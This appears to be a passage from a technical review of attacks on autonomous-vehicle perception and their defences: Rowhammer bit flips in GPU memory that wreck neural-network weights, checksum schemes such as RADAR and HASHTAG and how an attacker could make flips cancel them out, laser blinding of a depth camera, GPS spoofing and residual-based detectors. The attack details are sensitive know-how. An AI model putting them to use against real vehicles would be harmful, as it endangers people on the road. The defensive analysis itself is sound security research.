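ECC corrects two flipped bits if they fall in separate blocks of memory, typically 8 or 16 bytes each, but not if they fall in the same block. The search that Zhao and colleagues describe does not restrict the two bits to one block. Their accident rates therefore apply to memory without working ECC, and the rates with ECC could be much lower.

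### Real flips on graphics cards

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, caused real bit flips on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation graphics card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory. With the card's ECC switched off, they found eight flips across four memory banks. The same tests produced no flips on an A100, a server card with a different type of memory, or on a laptop RTX 3080.

They then used the flips against five image-recognition networks with 16-bit weights. A single flip in the highest exponent bit cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 80.26% to at most 0.08%. Flips in mantissa bits changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. Switching on ECC would have stopped this attack, but it uses about 6.5% of the memory and slows machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%.

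That defence has since weakened. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards, the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. The earlier attack had produced about 16. In 387 cases, two of the new flips fell in the same ECC block, an error that ECC can detect but not correct. In two other cases, three flips fell in the same block, which ECC can miss altogether. On an A6000 with ECC switched on, the attack caused an uncorrectable error about once an hour, and the researchers also gained control of the system.

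When a card of this generation detects an uncorrectable error, it aborts every program running on it and stays unusable until a reset. An attacker could therefore disable a moving car's driving computer just by causing an error that ECC detects but cannot correct.

None of this hardware is automotive. *GPUBreach* (2026), which describes another attack on the A6000, cites a security notice in which NVIDIA suggests that several generations of its GPUs may be affected, but this does not demonstrate an attack in a car. Embedded driving computers such as the QCar's Jetson typically use LPDDR memory, which the processor and GPU share. Researchers have caused bit flips in an older form of LPDDR on phones, so using LPDDR does not guarantee safety, but vulnerability varies even between individual chips.

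The GPU studies assume that the attacker can already run programs on the card, which is normal in a shared data centre. In a car, the attacker would first have to get a program onto the driving computer. Someone who has done that may have easier options, such as editing the label table, though flipping bits leaves every file intact.

### RADAR's grouped checksum

The obvious defence is to check the weights in memory while the network runs. Two designs from 2021 did this with low enough overhead for small computers, and researchers still compare later work with them.

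The first is RADAR, by Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021), in *RADAR*. It checks 8-bit weights as they move from DRAM into the processor's on-chip memory, just before the network uses them. RADAR divides each layer into groups, adds up the weights in each group to get a sum M, and reduces M to two bits:

S_A = ⌊M / 256⌋ mod 2

S_B = ⌊M / 128⌋ mod 2

The brackets mean rounding down, and "mod 2" gives 0 for an even number and 1 for an odd one. The correct two-bit signature of every group is stored in on-chip memory, which Rowhammer can't reach. The processor compares each new signature with the stored one.

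Take a group of four weights: 5, −3, 12 and 20. Flipping the highest bit of a weight adds or subtracts 128.

| Change | Sum M | S_A | S_B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 0 | 0 | Correct signature |
| 5 becomes −123 | −94 | 1 | 1 | Detected |
| 5 becomes −123 and 12 becomes −116 | −222 | 1 | 0 | Detected |
| 5 becomes −123 and −3 becomes 125 | 34 | 0 | 0 | Missed |

In the last row, one flip subtracts 128 and the other adds it back. An attacker who knows the formula could choose such pairs every time.

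Masking makes this harder by using a secret key to select which weights to negate before adding them up. If the key negates only the second weight, the correct sum is 5 + 3 + 12 + 20 = 40, with the signature 00. After the same two flips, the sum is −123 − 125 + 12 + 20 = −216 and the signature is 10, so RADAR detects the attack.

With a random key, masking alone misses any pair of highest-bit flips in one group half the time. Flips in opposite directions still cancel if the key negates both weights or neither. Flips in the same direction, which didn't cancel before masking, now cancel if the key negates just one of the weights.

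Interleaving deals with most of the remaining risk by building each group from weights that are far apart. With a spacing of eight, for example, the first group contains the weights at positions 0, 8, 16 and so on. The neighbouring weights 5 and −3 now belong to different groups, so each of those groups has just one highest-bit flip, which always changes S_B. Since the spacing is secret too, the attacker can't tell which weights share a group.

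Li and colleagues tested this on ResNet-18, an image classifier, using an attack that searches for the most damaging bits. Ten flips cut its accuracy from 69.79% to 0.18%. RADAR detected about 96% of the flipped bits and added 1.83% to the running time in a simulation of the processor. On the smaller ResNet-20, the overhead was 5.27%. Detecting a single flipped bit is enough to raise an alarm, so the share of attacks detected should be higher than 96%.

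Missed bits matter more for the repair, in which RADAR sets every weight in a flagged group to zero. This restored ResNet-18's accuracy to about 61% with groups of 512 weights and 66% with groups of 128. That is a large recovery, but a driving network that has lost several points of accuracy no longer performs as it did when its developers tested it.

RADAR is also less sensitive to changes in the lower bits. Flipping the second-highest bit of the weight 5 gives 69 and a sum of 98, but the signature stays 00, so the flip goes undetected. An attacker who avoids the highest bits needs about 30 flips instead of 10 to do similar damage to ResNet-20, and Li and colleagues suggest adding a third signature bit to counter such attacks. The published design also can't be applied directly to Supercombo, because it assumes 8-bit integer weights and openpilot's network uses floating-point ones.

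### HASHTAG and the choice of layers

Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021), in *HASHTAG*, save time by checking only the layers that an attacker is most likely to target. They score each weight p by how much the network's error L would change if the weight changed sign:

S(p) ∝ (p · ∂L/∂p)²

A weight scores highly if it is large and the model's error is sensitive to it. A layer's score is the average of its five highest-scoring weights, and HASHTAG checks only the layers with the highest scores.

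For each of these layers it computes an 8-bit Pearson hash, which processes the weights one at a time in a secret order:

h_n = T(h_{n−1} ⊕ x_n)

Here x_n is the next weight, ⊕ combines two numbers bit by bit (XOR), and T is a table that shuffles the numbers from 0 to 255. T never maps two different numbers to the same value, so if only one weight changes, the running value will differ from the original at that weight and at every later step, including the final hash.

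If two weights change, the second can undo the effect of the first, but only one of its 256 possible values does so. The chance of a miss is thus about 1/256 for each checked layer with several altered weights. If the attacker alters several weights in each of k checked layers, then:

probability of detection ≥ 1 − (1/256)^k

For one layer, the probability of detection is 99.6%. The paper gives (1/256)^k as the lower bound on detection, but by its own derivation this is the probability of a miss. Repeating the check doesn't improve the odds, because a change that passes once will pass every time until the system switches to a new table or order.

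In experiments, HASHTAG detected all 50 attacks on each of six image classifiers after checking one to five layers. As expected of a hash check, it raised no false alarms. On a Jetson TX2, an older computer in the same family as the QCar's, the check took 0.1 to 1.8 milliseconds, less than 1% of the time the GPU needed to process an image.

However, the bound doesn't cover layers that HASHTAG leaves unchecked, which is a large gap. Javaheripi and Koushanfar assume the attacker knows which layers are checked, but they tested a standard search for the most damaging bits, which doesn't try to avoid those layers. Their 100% detection rate shows that they predicted the targets of that search well. A better test would let the attacker repeat the search among the weights in the unchecked layers.

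### When the attacker searches again

In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran that kind of test on networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. The result depended on how the network produces those movements.

One model, from the OpenVLA family, outputs each action directly. Three targeted bit flips cut its success rate in simulation from 88% to 0%, while 300 random flips left it near normal. Gao and colleagues then barred the attack from one early layer, which holds 3.1% of the weights, and reran it on the rest. The robot succeeded in 80% of trials after three flips and 60% after a hundred. Protecting a random selection of weights of about the same size gave only 10% after three flips, so the benefit came from choosing that layer.

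Intuition was a poor guide to that choice. When they protected the final part of a related model's network, which produces the action, the attack targeted the early layer instead and still needed only three flips.

The second architecture, π0, starts from random noise and refines it into an action over ten steps. Defeating it took about a hundred chosen bit flips. But protecting 14% of the weights in its action-producing part failed, because the attacker could flip damaging bits elsewhere. A developer can't simply copy a list of protected layers from one architecture to another.

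These results are a best case for selective protection because Gao and colleagues made the protected weights impossible to attack, whereas a real checksum can miss changes and needs time to react. They also emulated the flips, even in a test with a real robot arm, which succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts without flips and 0 of 20 with a hundred chosen flips. The method would apply to a driving network, but the percentages would probably differ.

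### Detecting flips from the network's behaviour

*BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) is an anomaly detector that monitors a network's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Because it doesn't check weights, it doesn't have to choose which ones to check. It records statistics such as the share of activations near zero and the spread of their values, then compares them with a profile of the clean network. A small classifier decides whether the difference looks like an attack.

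It works best when the damage is large:

| Flipped bits | Detection accuracy | False positives | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent | 95–98% | 2–3% | 1–2% |
| Sign | 90–93% | 5% | 5–7% |
| Mantissa | 70–75% | 10–15% | 15–20% |

Weak detection of mantissa flips is tolerable because they rarely do much harm. False positives are a bigger problem for a car. If a network processes 20 frames per second and the detector judges each frame separately, a 3% false-positive rate means a false alarm about every two seconds. Rahaman and colleagues also leave for future work how the detector handles harmless changes in its input. An obvious test would be a car driving from sunshine into a tunnel.

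After an alarm, BARE-AI finds the layers whose activations have shifted most and repairs them. It measures how far each weight w lies from the clean layer's mean μ, in units of the standard deviation σ:

z = (w − μ) / σ

If z is too large in either direction, BARE-AI resets the weight to the mean. The method needs only two stored numbers per layer and no clean copy of the model. It works well when a flip has made a weight enormous. ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 69.8% to 0.1% after 15 flips and recovered to 67.4%. Language models recovered much less. Llama-3.2-1B fell from 67.3% to 22% and recovered only to 27%.

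The formula handles sign flips poorly. If a layer's mean is near zero, a weight that flips from 0.8 to −0.8 is as far from the mean as before, so any threshold that resets the flipped weight would also have reset the original. The results fit this explanation. After 100 sign flips in large weights, the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on small images fell from 93.1% to 29.3%, and the repair restored it only to 46.9%. Another table in the paper lists 94.1% recovery for the same network, dataset and post-attack accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with the 46.9% figure.

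Rahaman and colleagues estimate a delay of about 10% per image, or 6% with fewer statistics, from a chip design that they synthesised but didn't build. That design contains a tiny neural network, but the detection rates come from a larger combination of three classifiers, running in software on a workstation GPU. The tiny network's accuracy on its own is still unknown.

### An attacker who knows the scheme

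The checks that take little compute rely on secrets, but a cryptographic hash doesn't have to. Knowing the car's hash function (SHA-256), the order of the weights and even the baseline digest doesn't help an attacker forge a match.

| Check | What must stay secret | Chance that tampering passes |
|---|---|---|
| RADAR | Masking key and spacing | 1/2 for two highest-bit flips in one group |
| HASHTAG | Order of the weights | About 1/256 for several changed weights in one checked layer |
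| SHA-256 over all weights | Nothing | Negligible |
| SILK | 128-bit key | Less than 1 in 10³⁶ over 64 attempts |

If the secrets leak, an attacker can work out which changes cancel out in RADAR or HASHTAG. *SANAI* (2026) hides keyed error-correcting bits inside the weights and acknowledges a similar limit, stating that its recovery mechanism is "not claimed to be a cryptographic guarantee".

Whether this matters depends on how freely the attacker can change memory. The first GPU attack produced only about 16 flips per gigabyte, and some did negligible damage. With so few flips, an attacker may still hit one damaging bit, but finding a second weak cell exactly where it would cancel the first is much harder, so a lightweight checksum offers good protection. Hundreds of thousands of flips per gigabyte give the attacker many more combinations to choose from. *GPUBreach* uses flips to gain the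 ability to read and write GPU memory at will. An attacker can then rewrite whole layers, and a check that assumes a handful of flips is no longer enough.

For a small driving model, the speed advantage of a simple checksum may matter little. A network with ten million weights at four bytes each occupies 40 megabytes, which one Jetson core could hash in about 36 milliseconds at the 1.1 gigabytes per second measured for file hashing. Checking the copy in memory once a second would use roughly 4% of the core and catch a lasting flip in about a second at worst. That is well within the average of 3.6 seconds that Zhao and colleagues measured before a hazard, though barely in time for the fastest steering faults. This approach is too slow for a 20-gigabyte model, because one pass takes 18 seconds.

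SILK is meant to give large models cryptographic protection without that wait. It hides short check values in the lowest bits of the weights and places a small circuit between the memory and the chip that runs the network. As the weights stream in, the circuit checks them with a secret key. The chip can start computing after a partial check, but its results can't leave until the full check passes. In simulations with a small language model, SILK added 0.41% to the time needed to read the weights through the network, compared with 1.95% for a more conventional keyed design.

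Qi and colleagues tested language models, not driving models, and SILK needs hardware that current driving computers don't have. SILK also assumes that everything on the chip can be trusted, and it doesn't cover physical attacks. When a check fails, the chip discards the result, which keeps a corrupted steering command from reaching the wheels but also leaves the car without a new command.

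## A depth camera blinded by a laser

Shining a laser into a camera doesn't alter any files or corrupt memory, so every integrity hash still matches, and the neural network applies the correct weights to a useless image. Detecting the attack requires monitoring the car's sensors or its behaviour.

Simple equipment can blind a camera. According to *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020), researchers in 2014 aimed a red laser at a MobilEye C2-270, a driver-assistance camera mounted on the windscreen. A short burst blinded the camera almost completely, and it never recovered. An infrared LED did not blind it, because the camera filters out infrared light.

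In *An Anomaly Behavior Analysis Framework for Securing Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2023), Abrar and Hariri blinded a QCar's depth camera and trained classifiers to recognise the attack from the car's driving data. Tsai and colleagues present the same data and results in their 2026 chapter, alongside the hash check.

### The laser and its log

A depth camera measures the distance to whatever appears at each pixel. The QCar uses an Intel RealSense depth camera to brake for obstacles, and the attack was meant to disrupt that braking. The car was an earlier model than the one in the hash experiments and ran on a Jetson TX2.

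An Arduino, a small programmable controller, switched a wide-beam laser on and off. It logged the time and the laser's state, with 1 for on and 0 for off. The car and the controller started together and recorded at the same rate, so the researchers could match the driving data to the laser's state. They later deleted some entries to correct timing errors.

The log is a strength of the experiment. Without it, someone would have to judge from the car's driving when each attack began, and would overlook attacks with no visible effect. But the log records only whether the laser was on, not whether it had any effect, and a car with a blinded camera may drive normally on an empty stretch of floor.

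The researchers published the recordings as the AVP-Dataset, which has 88,976 samples. Of these, 45,001 are normal and the rest are in two attack sets of 16,119 and 27,856. The normal recordings cover driving at various speeds, braking for obstacles and following an obstacle, while the attack recordings cover only driving and braking.

Neither publication gives the sampling rate. At 10 samples per second, the data would cover about two and a half hours of driving, and at 100 per second about 15 minutes. Without the rate, nobody can convert the results into a detection delay or a number of false alarms per hour.

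### Choosing what to record

Abrar and Hariri used a physical model of the car to decide which quantities to record. Their dynamic bicycle model simplifies the car to one front wheel and one rear wheel. It describes the car's motion by its sideways velocity v_y and its yaw rate r, which is how fast it turns. The input is the steering angle δ. For a QCar moving at 1 metre per second, they arrive at these equations:

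rate of change of v_y = 0.74 v_y − 0.37 δ

rate of change of r = 1.16 r − 3.62 δ

The signs appear to be the wrong way round. As printed, they would make a small sideways slip double in less than a second even with the wheels straight, whereas real tyres damp it. Reversing all four signs gives a stable car that turns in the direction it is steered, and also agrees with the paper's own equations for the tyre forces.

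The slip in the signs probably did no harm to the detector, because the classifiers work on measured values instead of residuals, and the model only guided the choice of features. The dataset has eleven:

- the timestamp
- whether the car is armed
- the desired speed
- the measured speed, and its forward and sideways components
- the distance to the obstacle
- the steering angle
- the yaw angle and yaw rate
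- the throttle

The model is also poorly suited to this attack because it describes how a car slides and turns, while a blinded depth camera affects how it brakes. The most useful features for detecting the attack are probably obstacle distance, speed and throttle. Abrar and Hariri don't report how much each feature contributed, though a random forest makes this easy to estimate.

The paper lists the timestamp as a feature and doesn't mention removing it before training. A classifier that receives the timestamp could learn when the laser recordings took place instead of what the laser does to the car.

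### From a sample to an alarm

The best classifier was a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes/no tests to a sample's features, such as whether the obstacle distance is more than 1.5 metres, then whether the throttle is above 10%. The answers lead to an end point called a leaf. If 8 of the 10 training samples that reached a leaf came from the attack, the tree gives any new sample that reaches it a 0.8 probability of coming from the attack.

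A single tree tends to fit accidents in its training data. The algorithm therefore builds each tree from a different random draw of the samples, and considers only a random selection of the features at each test. The forest's score for a sample s is the average over all B trees:

f(s) = (p₁(s) + p₂(s) + … + p_B(s)) / B

Suppose the three trees in a forest assign probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3 to a sample. The score is their average, 0.6. The detector raises an alarm if the threshold T is 0.5, but not if it is 0.7.

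The forest trains on both normal and attack samples, so its score reflects whether a sample looks more like the laser recordings or the normal ones. Strictly speaking, this isn't an anomaly score, which would measure distance from a model of normal driving.

### Seven classifiers and a missing figure

Abrar and Hariri compared seven classifiers using stratified five-fold cross-validation. They divided the data into five parts, each meant to contain the same share of attack samples as the whole dataset, then trained each classifier on four parts and tested it on the fifth.

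The paper reports precision, recall, accuracy and the F1 score, but no false-positive rate for this comparison. The other figures are enough to calculate it. For the random forest:

- It flagged 0.894 × 43,975 ≈ 39,310 attack samples.
- With a precision of 0.801, it flagged 39,310 / 0.801 ≈ 49,080 samples in total.
- The difference, about 9,770, is the number of normal samples it flagged.
- The false-positive rate is 9,770 / 45,001, or about 22%.

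The same calculation for every classifier gives the last column of this table:

| Classifier | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | False-positive rate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.801 | 0.894 | 0.838 | 22% |
| Logistic regression | 0.800 | 0.872 | 0.829 | 21% |
| K-nearest neighbour | 0.793 | 0.877 | 0.826 | 22% |
| Multi-layer perceptron | 0.786 | 0.874 | 0.820 | 23% |
| Support vector classifier | 0.742 | 0.913 | 0.800 | 31% |
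| XGBoost | 0.751 | 0.876 | 0.795 | 28% |
| Naive Bayes | 0.692 | 0.923 | 0.759 | 40% |

The best classifier flagged more than one in five normal samples and missed about one in ten attack samples. That false positive rate is far too high for a detector that triggers any serious response.

Naive Bayes and the support vector classifier caught more attack samples than the random forest, but also flagged many more normal ones. The statement in both publications that the random forest scored highest on all four measures is therefore wrong for recall.

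The top four classifiers work in different ways, yet their accuracies all lie between 82% and 84%. Logistic regression, which essentially adds up the weighted features, comes within a percentage point of the forest. This suggests that the data limit accuracy more than the algorithms do. If the laser is on but the car has nothing to brake for, the sample may be indistinguishable from normal driving, so any classifier would have to guess.

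The classifiers also evaluate each sample on its own. An obstacle distance of four metres is normal by itself, but a jump from one metre to four between consecutive samples is unusual. Adding recent changes in the readings as features might improve detection more than switching to a better classifier.

### 22% or 3.98%

A second experiment gives a much more favourable result. To choose the threshold, Abrar and Hariri plotted the random forest's scores for one test fold and counted how many samples fell on the wrong side of various limits. Their counts amount to the following:

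| Samples | On the wrong side | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, scoring above 0.3 | 293 of 3,893 | 7.52% |
| Normal, scoring above 0.4 | 155 of 3,893 | 3.98% |
| Attack, scoring below 0.5 | 0 of 13,902 | 0% |
| Attack, scoring below 0.6 | 26 of 13,902 | 0.19% |

They recommend a threshold between 0.4 and 0.5, with a false-positive rate of 3.98% and no missed attacks. On these figures, a threshold just under 0.5 is the best choice in that range, because no attack sample scores below 0.5 and raising the threshold from 0.4 can therefore only remove false positives.

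But the results of the two experiments don't agree. At the error rates from the classifier comparison, the forest should have flagged about 845 of the 3,893 normal samples and missed about 1,470 of the 13,902 attack samples. Instead, it flagged 155 normal samples and missed no attack samples. Changing the threshold can't explain this, because it can't lower both kinds of error at once.

The fold's class balance is also odd. The fold has 17,795 samples, a fifth of the dataset as expected, but 3,893 are normal and 13,902 are attacks. A stratified fold of that size would have about 9,000 normal samples and 8,795 attack samples. Chance isn't a plausible explanation, since even an unstratified random split would almost always come within 200 samples of those numbers.

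The 2023 paper and the 2026 chapter both report the uneven fold without explaining it. The 22% is more trustworthy because that experiment is at least internally consistent: for all seven classifiers, the reported accuracy matches the precision and recall, assuming the full dataset's mix of normal and attack samples. The better result may have occurred because the forest had already trained on some of the samples in the fold, since random forests often separate their own training data almost perfectly. Anyone with the public dataset could rerun both experiments to check.

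Even if the 3.98% is correct for that fold, it is somewhat optimistic, because Abrar and Hariri picked the threshold using the same samples on which they report the errors. The usual remedy is to choose the threshold on one set of drives and measure the errors on another.

The right threshold also depends on what the car does after an alarm. A low threshold makes sense if the car only gives more weight to another sensor, because a false alarm then does little harm, but a false alarm that makes the car brake hard in traffic is dangerous.

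### Near-copies in the test data

A random split of driving data is risky because consecutive samples are nearly identical. At 100 samples per second, a QCar travelling at 1 metre per second moves only one centimetre between samples.

If researchers shuffle the samples before splitting them into five folds, each neighbour of a test sample has an 80% chance of being in the training data, and there is a 96% chance that at least one of the two neighbours is. A classifier can then score well by memorizing near-copies of the test samples, so its score is weak evidence of how it would do on a new drive.

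Neither publication says whether the researchers shuffled the data. The main comparison suggests that this kind of leakage was limited. K-nearest neighbour classifies a sample by the labels of the most similar training samples, so it should benefit a great deal from near-copies, but it reached only 82.6%. Perhaps consecutive samples stayed in the same fold, or were too noisy to look alike. The near-perfect separation in the threshold experiment looks much more like a result of leakage.

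Keeping consecutive samples together doesn't remove the problem entirely. The normal and attack samples come from separate sets of recordings, which may differ in ways unrelated to the laser. One known difference is that only the normal recordings include obstacle following. A classifier could learn that a car following an obstacle is never under attack, a rule that would raise its accuracy on this dataset but be dangerous on the road.

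A fairer test would hold out whole drives from training, and the attack recordings would need to contain the same manoeuvres as the normal ones.

### Can the detector catch a new attack?

In the laser experiment, all seven classifiers were trained on labelled examples of the laser attack and then tested on more samples of the same attack, from the same car and laser. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether the detector can catch previously unseen attacks, which is the strength that Tsai and colleagues claim for anomaly detection.

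The random forest may not do well on a different attack. If an attacker made the depth camera report an obstacle that isn't there, the car would brake, its speed would fall and the obstacle distance would shrink, just as with a real obstacle. The forest was trained on many such samples, all labelled "normal", so it would probably give the attack a low score.

A forest has no built-in way to recognise that a sample is unlike anything in its training data. Suppose the fastest training sample had a speed of 2 metres per second, and a falsified sensor now reports 40. Every test on speed gives the same result for 40 as for 2, so the sample lands in a leaf with ordinary fast driving. If the training samples in that leaf were normal, the tree returns a low probability of an anomaly, even though the car could never reach that speed.

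The simplest way to test the claim would be to train on one attack and test on another. The AVP-Dataset contains only one kind of attack, so this would require new recordings.

### Training on normal data only

A detector trained only on normal data fits the definition of anomaly detection more closely, because every attack is new to it. *Cyberattack Resilience of Autonomous Vehicle Sensor Systems* (2025) tests such a detector in the CARLA simulator. This detector also scores the camera images, whereas the one in the QCar work scores the car's motion. The simulated car's sensors recorded 10 times per second over more than 160 runs.

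The detector, EfficientAD, has two neural networks. A "teacher" network turns each image into a set of features, and a "student" network trains on normal images to reproduce the teacher's output. The two outputs agree closely on images that resemble the training data. They differ on unfamiliar images because the student's training didn't include anything similar. The size of the difference is the anomaly score.

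The study applied this to an ordinary colour camera and to an event camera, a sensor that records changes in brightness at each pixel instead of whole frames. The attack on the colour camera turned 80% of the pixels black or white at random. The attack on the event camera flooded it with false brightness changes. In some runs, a filter tried to clean up the data. The average anomaly scores were:

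| Condition | Colour camera | Event camera |
|---|---|---|
| Normal driving | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| Attack, no filter | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| Attack, with filter | 0.38 | 0.55 |

The abstract gives a detection accuracy of over 95% with fewer than 5% false positives. The results section reports only average scores and the spread of the normal scores, without a threshold or a count of errors, so these percentages are hard to check.

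The results for the colour camera are plausible. The normal scores are all zero to six decimal places, which suggests the software rounds low scores down to zero. Any attack that scores consistently above zero would then be easy to detect. But this attack was easy to detect anyway, since an image with four-fifths of its pixels replaced is obviously broken.

For the event camera, the percentages don't fit the scores. Normal scores had a standard deviation of 0.12, so the average attack score was only about 1.2 standard deviations above the normal average. If the normal scores follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 5% of normal frames would be about 0.81. That is higher than the average attack score, so the detector would probably miss more than half of the attack frames.

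The detector performed worse with the filter on. Attacked frames from the event camera then scored lower on average than normal ones, so no alarm threshold could separate them properly. The study presents the lower score as a sign that the filter stabilises the data, but also describes the filtered data as still compromised. If the data is still compromised, the filter removed the signs of the attack but not all of the damage. Running the detector on unfiltered data would be safer.

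Training on normal data also has a drawback, because the detector flags whatever is unfamiliar, whether or not it is an attack. Low sun shining straight into the lens could score as high as a laser if the training drives all took place around noon. A supervised classifier can learn to tell the two apart if someone records and labels examples of both. An attacker may also be able to keep the score low by making small, carefully chosen changes to an image. The study acknowledges this weakness but didn't test it.

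Some designs use knowledge of the attack without relying on the car's motion. Vanderbilt University's *Blinded by the Beam* (2026) describes a detector for laser attacks on cameras that combines statistical and geometric features of the image. Basic filters and colour analysis are enough to detect beams that leave obvious marks, but subtler ones require the geometric features. The detector identified attacks with over 90% accuracy on a compact computer. Because it examines the image, such a detector could raise an alarm before the car has anything to brake for.

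## False GPS positions and altered commands

The classifiers in the laser experiment learned from recordings to recognise attacks. A detector can instead measure how far sensor readings differ from the predictions of a model based on the laws of motion. If a car's GPS receiver reports a jump of 30 metres in a tenth of a second, the receiver must be wrong. Akowuah and Kong use the term "physical invariant" for a property that always holds in a physical system, such as the link between a car's speed and its position.

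The model predicts the car's next state from its current state and its steering and throttle commands. If the difference between the predicted and measured states (the residual) stays large, that points to a false sensor reading or an altered command.

### One step of the bicycle model

Abrar and Hariri's bicycle model included tyre forces. A simpler version leaves them out and needs only the car's geometry. Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues (2020), in *SAVIOR*, write it like this:

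β = arctan( l_r / (l_f + l_r) · tan δ )

rate of change of x = v cos(ψ + β)

rate of change of y = v sin(ψ + β)

rate of change of ψ = (v / l_r) sin β

rate of change of v = a

Here x and y give the car's position, ψ (psi) its heading, v its speed, a its acceleration and δ its steering angle. The distances from the centre of mass to the front and rear axles are l_f and l_r. β (beta) is the angle between the car's heading and the direction its centre of mass is moving, which differ slightly in a bend.

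Suppose a car heads along the x axis at a steady 10 metres per second, with both axles 1.4 metres from its centre of mass, and steers 5 degrees to the left. The model's prediction for the next 0.1 seconds is:

- β = arctan(0.5 × tan 5°) = 2.5°
- forward movement = 10 × cos 2.5° × 0.1 = 1.00 metres
- sideways movement = 10 × sin 2.5° × 0.1 = 0.04 metres
- change of heading = (10 / 1.4) × sin 2.5° × 0.1 = 0.031 radians, or 1.8°

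If the GPS receiver puts the car 0.54 metres to the left instead of 0.04, the residual is half a metre. This is weak evidence of tampering, because an ordinary receiver is often off by more than that.

The gyroscope, which measures how fast the car turns, should read about 18 degrees per second. If it reads zero, noise can't explain the difference. The steering may never have received the 5-degree command, or the gyroscope reading may be false. The car may also be sliding on ice, where the model fails because it assumes that the tyres don't slip sideways. Wheel-speed sensors can help identify the cause, since the outer wheels turn faster than the inner ones in a bend.

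The result also depends on where the detector reads the command. If an attacker changes a 5-degree steering command to zero before the detector reads it, the model predicts a straight path, the car drives straight and the residual is zero. Quinonez and colleagues designed their detector mainly for attacks from outside the vehicle. They write that, to detect attacks from compromised control modules, it would have to read the sensors directly and be the only module that can send commands to the motors. That would stop a module from bypassing the detector, but a wrong turn ordered by the planner would still look physically normal.

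Remote driving makes this gap easy to exploit because the steering commands arrive over a mobile network. *Cyber-physical Security Analysis of Teleoperated Autonomous Road Vehicles* (Ghosh, 2024) therefore proposes a two-stage detector. The first stage checks the command against the driving context to find turns in the wrong direction or at the wrong time, and the second uses the vehicle's physics.

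### The cumulative-sum test

Since a single moderate residual proves little, the detector needs a way to add up evidence. The cumulative-sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954, keeps a running score S:

S(k) = max(0, S(k−1) + |r(k)| − b)

Here r(k) is the residual of reading k. The allowance b is slightly larger than the average size of a normal residual, so the score S falls back towards zero during normal driving. The detector raises an alarm when S exceeds the threshold τ (tau).

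Take a GPS receiver that reports once a second, with b = 0.5 metres and τ = 2 metres. An attacker starts to falsify the position at the fifth reading:

| Reading | Size of residual (m) | Score S (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 5 (attack begins) | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 2.2 (alarm) |

A detector that checked each reading separately against a 1.5-metre limit would have missed the attack, but the cumulative sum detects it on the fourth false reading. If the attacked residuals average m, the score rises by about m − b per reading, so the delay is roughly τ / (m − b) readings. With m = 1.05, the delay is about 3.6 readings, which is consistent with the table.

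Raising τ delays the alarm in proportion. But it makes false alarms much rarer, because a false alarm then needs a longer run of unluckily large residuals, and the probability of such a run shrinks exponentially with τ. Delay therefore grows only with the logarithm of the permitted time between false alarms. Gary Lorden proved this in 1971 for the standard form of the test, which adds up log-likelihood ratios instead of |r| − b:

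delay ≈ ln(γ) / D

γ (gamma) is the average number of readings between false alarms, and D measures how much evidence one attacked reading provides on average. If the noise follows a bell curve and the attack shifts the readings by one standard deviation, D is 1/2. For a shift of half a standard deviation it is only 1/8. For a sensor with ten readings per second, the formula gives these delays:

| Shift caused by the attack | One false alarm per hour | One per 1,000 hours |
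|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation | 2.1 s | 3.5 s |
| Half a standard deviation | 8.4 s | 13.9 s |

In the first row, making false alarms a thousand times rarer adds 1.4 seconds to the detection delay, which is worthwhile. Halving the size of the attack quadruples the delay, so a subtle attack adds far more delay than a cautious threshold does. The formula assumes that the errors of successive readings are independent and that the designer knows the size of the shift. GPS errors often persist for many readings, for instance next to a tall building, so false alarms would come sooner in practice than the formula predicts.

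### GPS-IDS and a rover at 80 metres per second

In *GPS-IDS*, Abrar, Yousseef and colleagues (2024) attacked a physical one-tenth-scale rover with false GPS signals, a technique known as spoofing. The rover followed waypoints at up to 2.5 metres per second. A Raspberry Pi computer and a small radio transmitter produced the signals, at a power that kept their range below three metres.

The researchers drove 180 normal rounds and 65 attack rounds in Tucson, Arizona. Each attack round had 10 seconds of normal driving and then 300 seconds of spoofing. The rover logged one sample per second.

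Their model combines the bicycle model with the navigation software. The software uses the GPS position to compute a target heading, then the cross-track error, which is the distance between the rover and its planned path. A controller converts that error into a steering command, so a false GPS position produces a false error and the wheels turn in response.

The researchers took 14 features from this model. Six describe the GPS signal, including latitude, longitude and the number of satellites. The others are the cross-track error, the steering angle and six measures of the rover's motion.

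GPS-IDS uses the physics only to guide the choice of features for trained classifiers, as in the laser experiment, and doesn't compute residuals from the model. The model would have been a weak basis for residuals. Abrar and colleagues set the tyre stiffness to 1 instead of measuring it, and their equations for the rover appear to have the same reversed signs as those for the QCar. They checked the model by comparing the overall spread of predicted and measured values, which doesn't show that its predictions are correct at any particular moment.

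The best of seven classifiers was a multi-layer perceptron, a small neural network. The researchers trained it on each of three sets of recordings in turn and tested it on all three. The campus set has 62,042 samples, the set from a park about four miles away has 6,890, and a single session that captures the start of an attack has 636. Its F1 scores were:

| Trained on | Tested on campus | Tested in the park | Tested on the single session |
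|---|---|---|---|
| Campus | 94.8% | 99.0% | 95.8% |
| Park | 92.4% | 99.2% | 97.7% |
| Single session | 78.4% | 98.0% | 95.3% |

The average is 94.4%. Testing on separate drives in a new place is an improvement on the laser experiment. The network performed well, but after training in the park, a random forest caught only 58% of the attack samples on campus, and a support vector classifier caught 6%. This may be partly because the park recordings contain no spoofing during turns.

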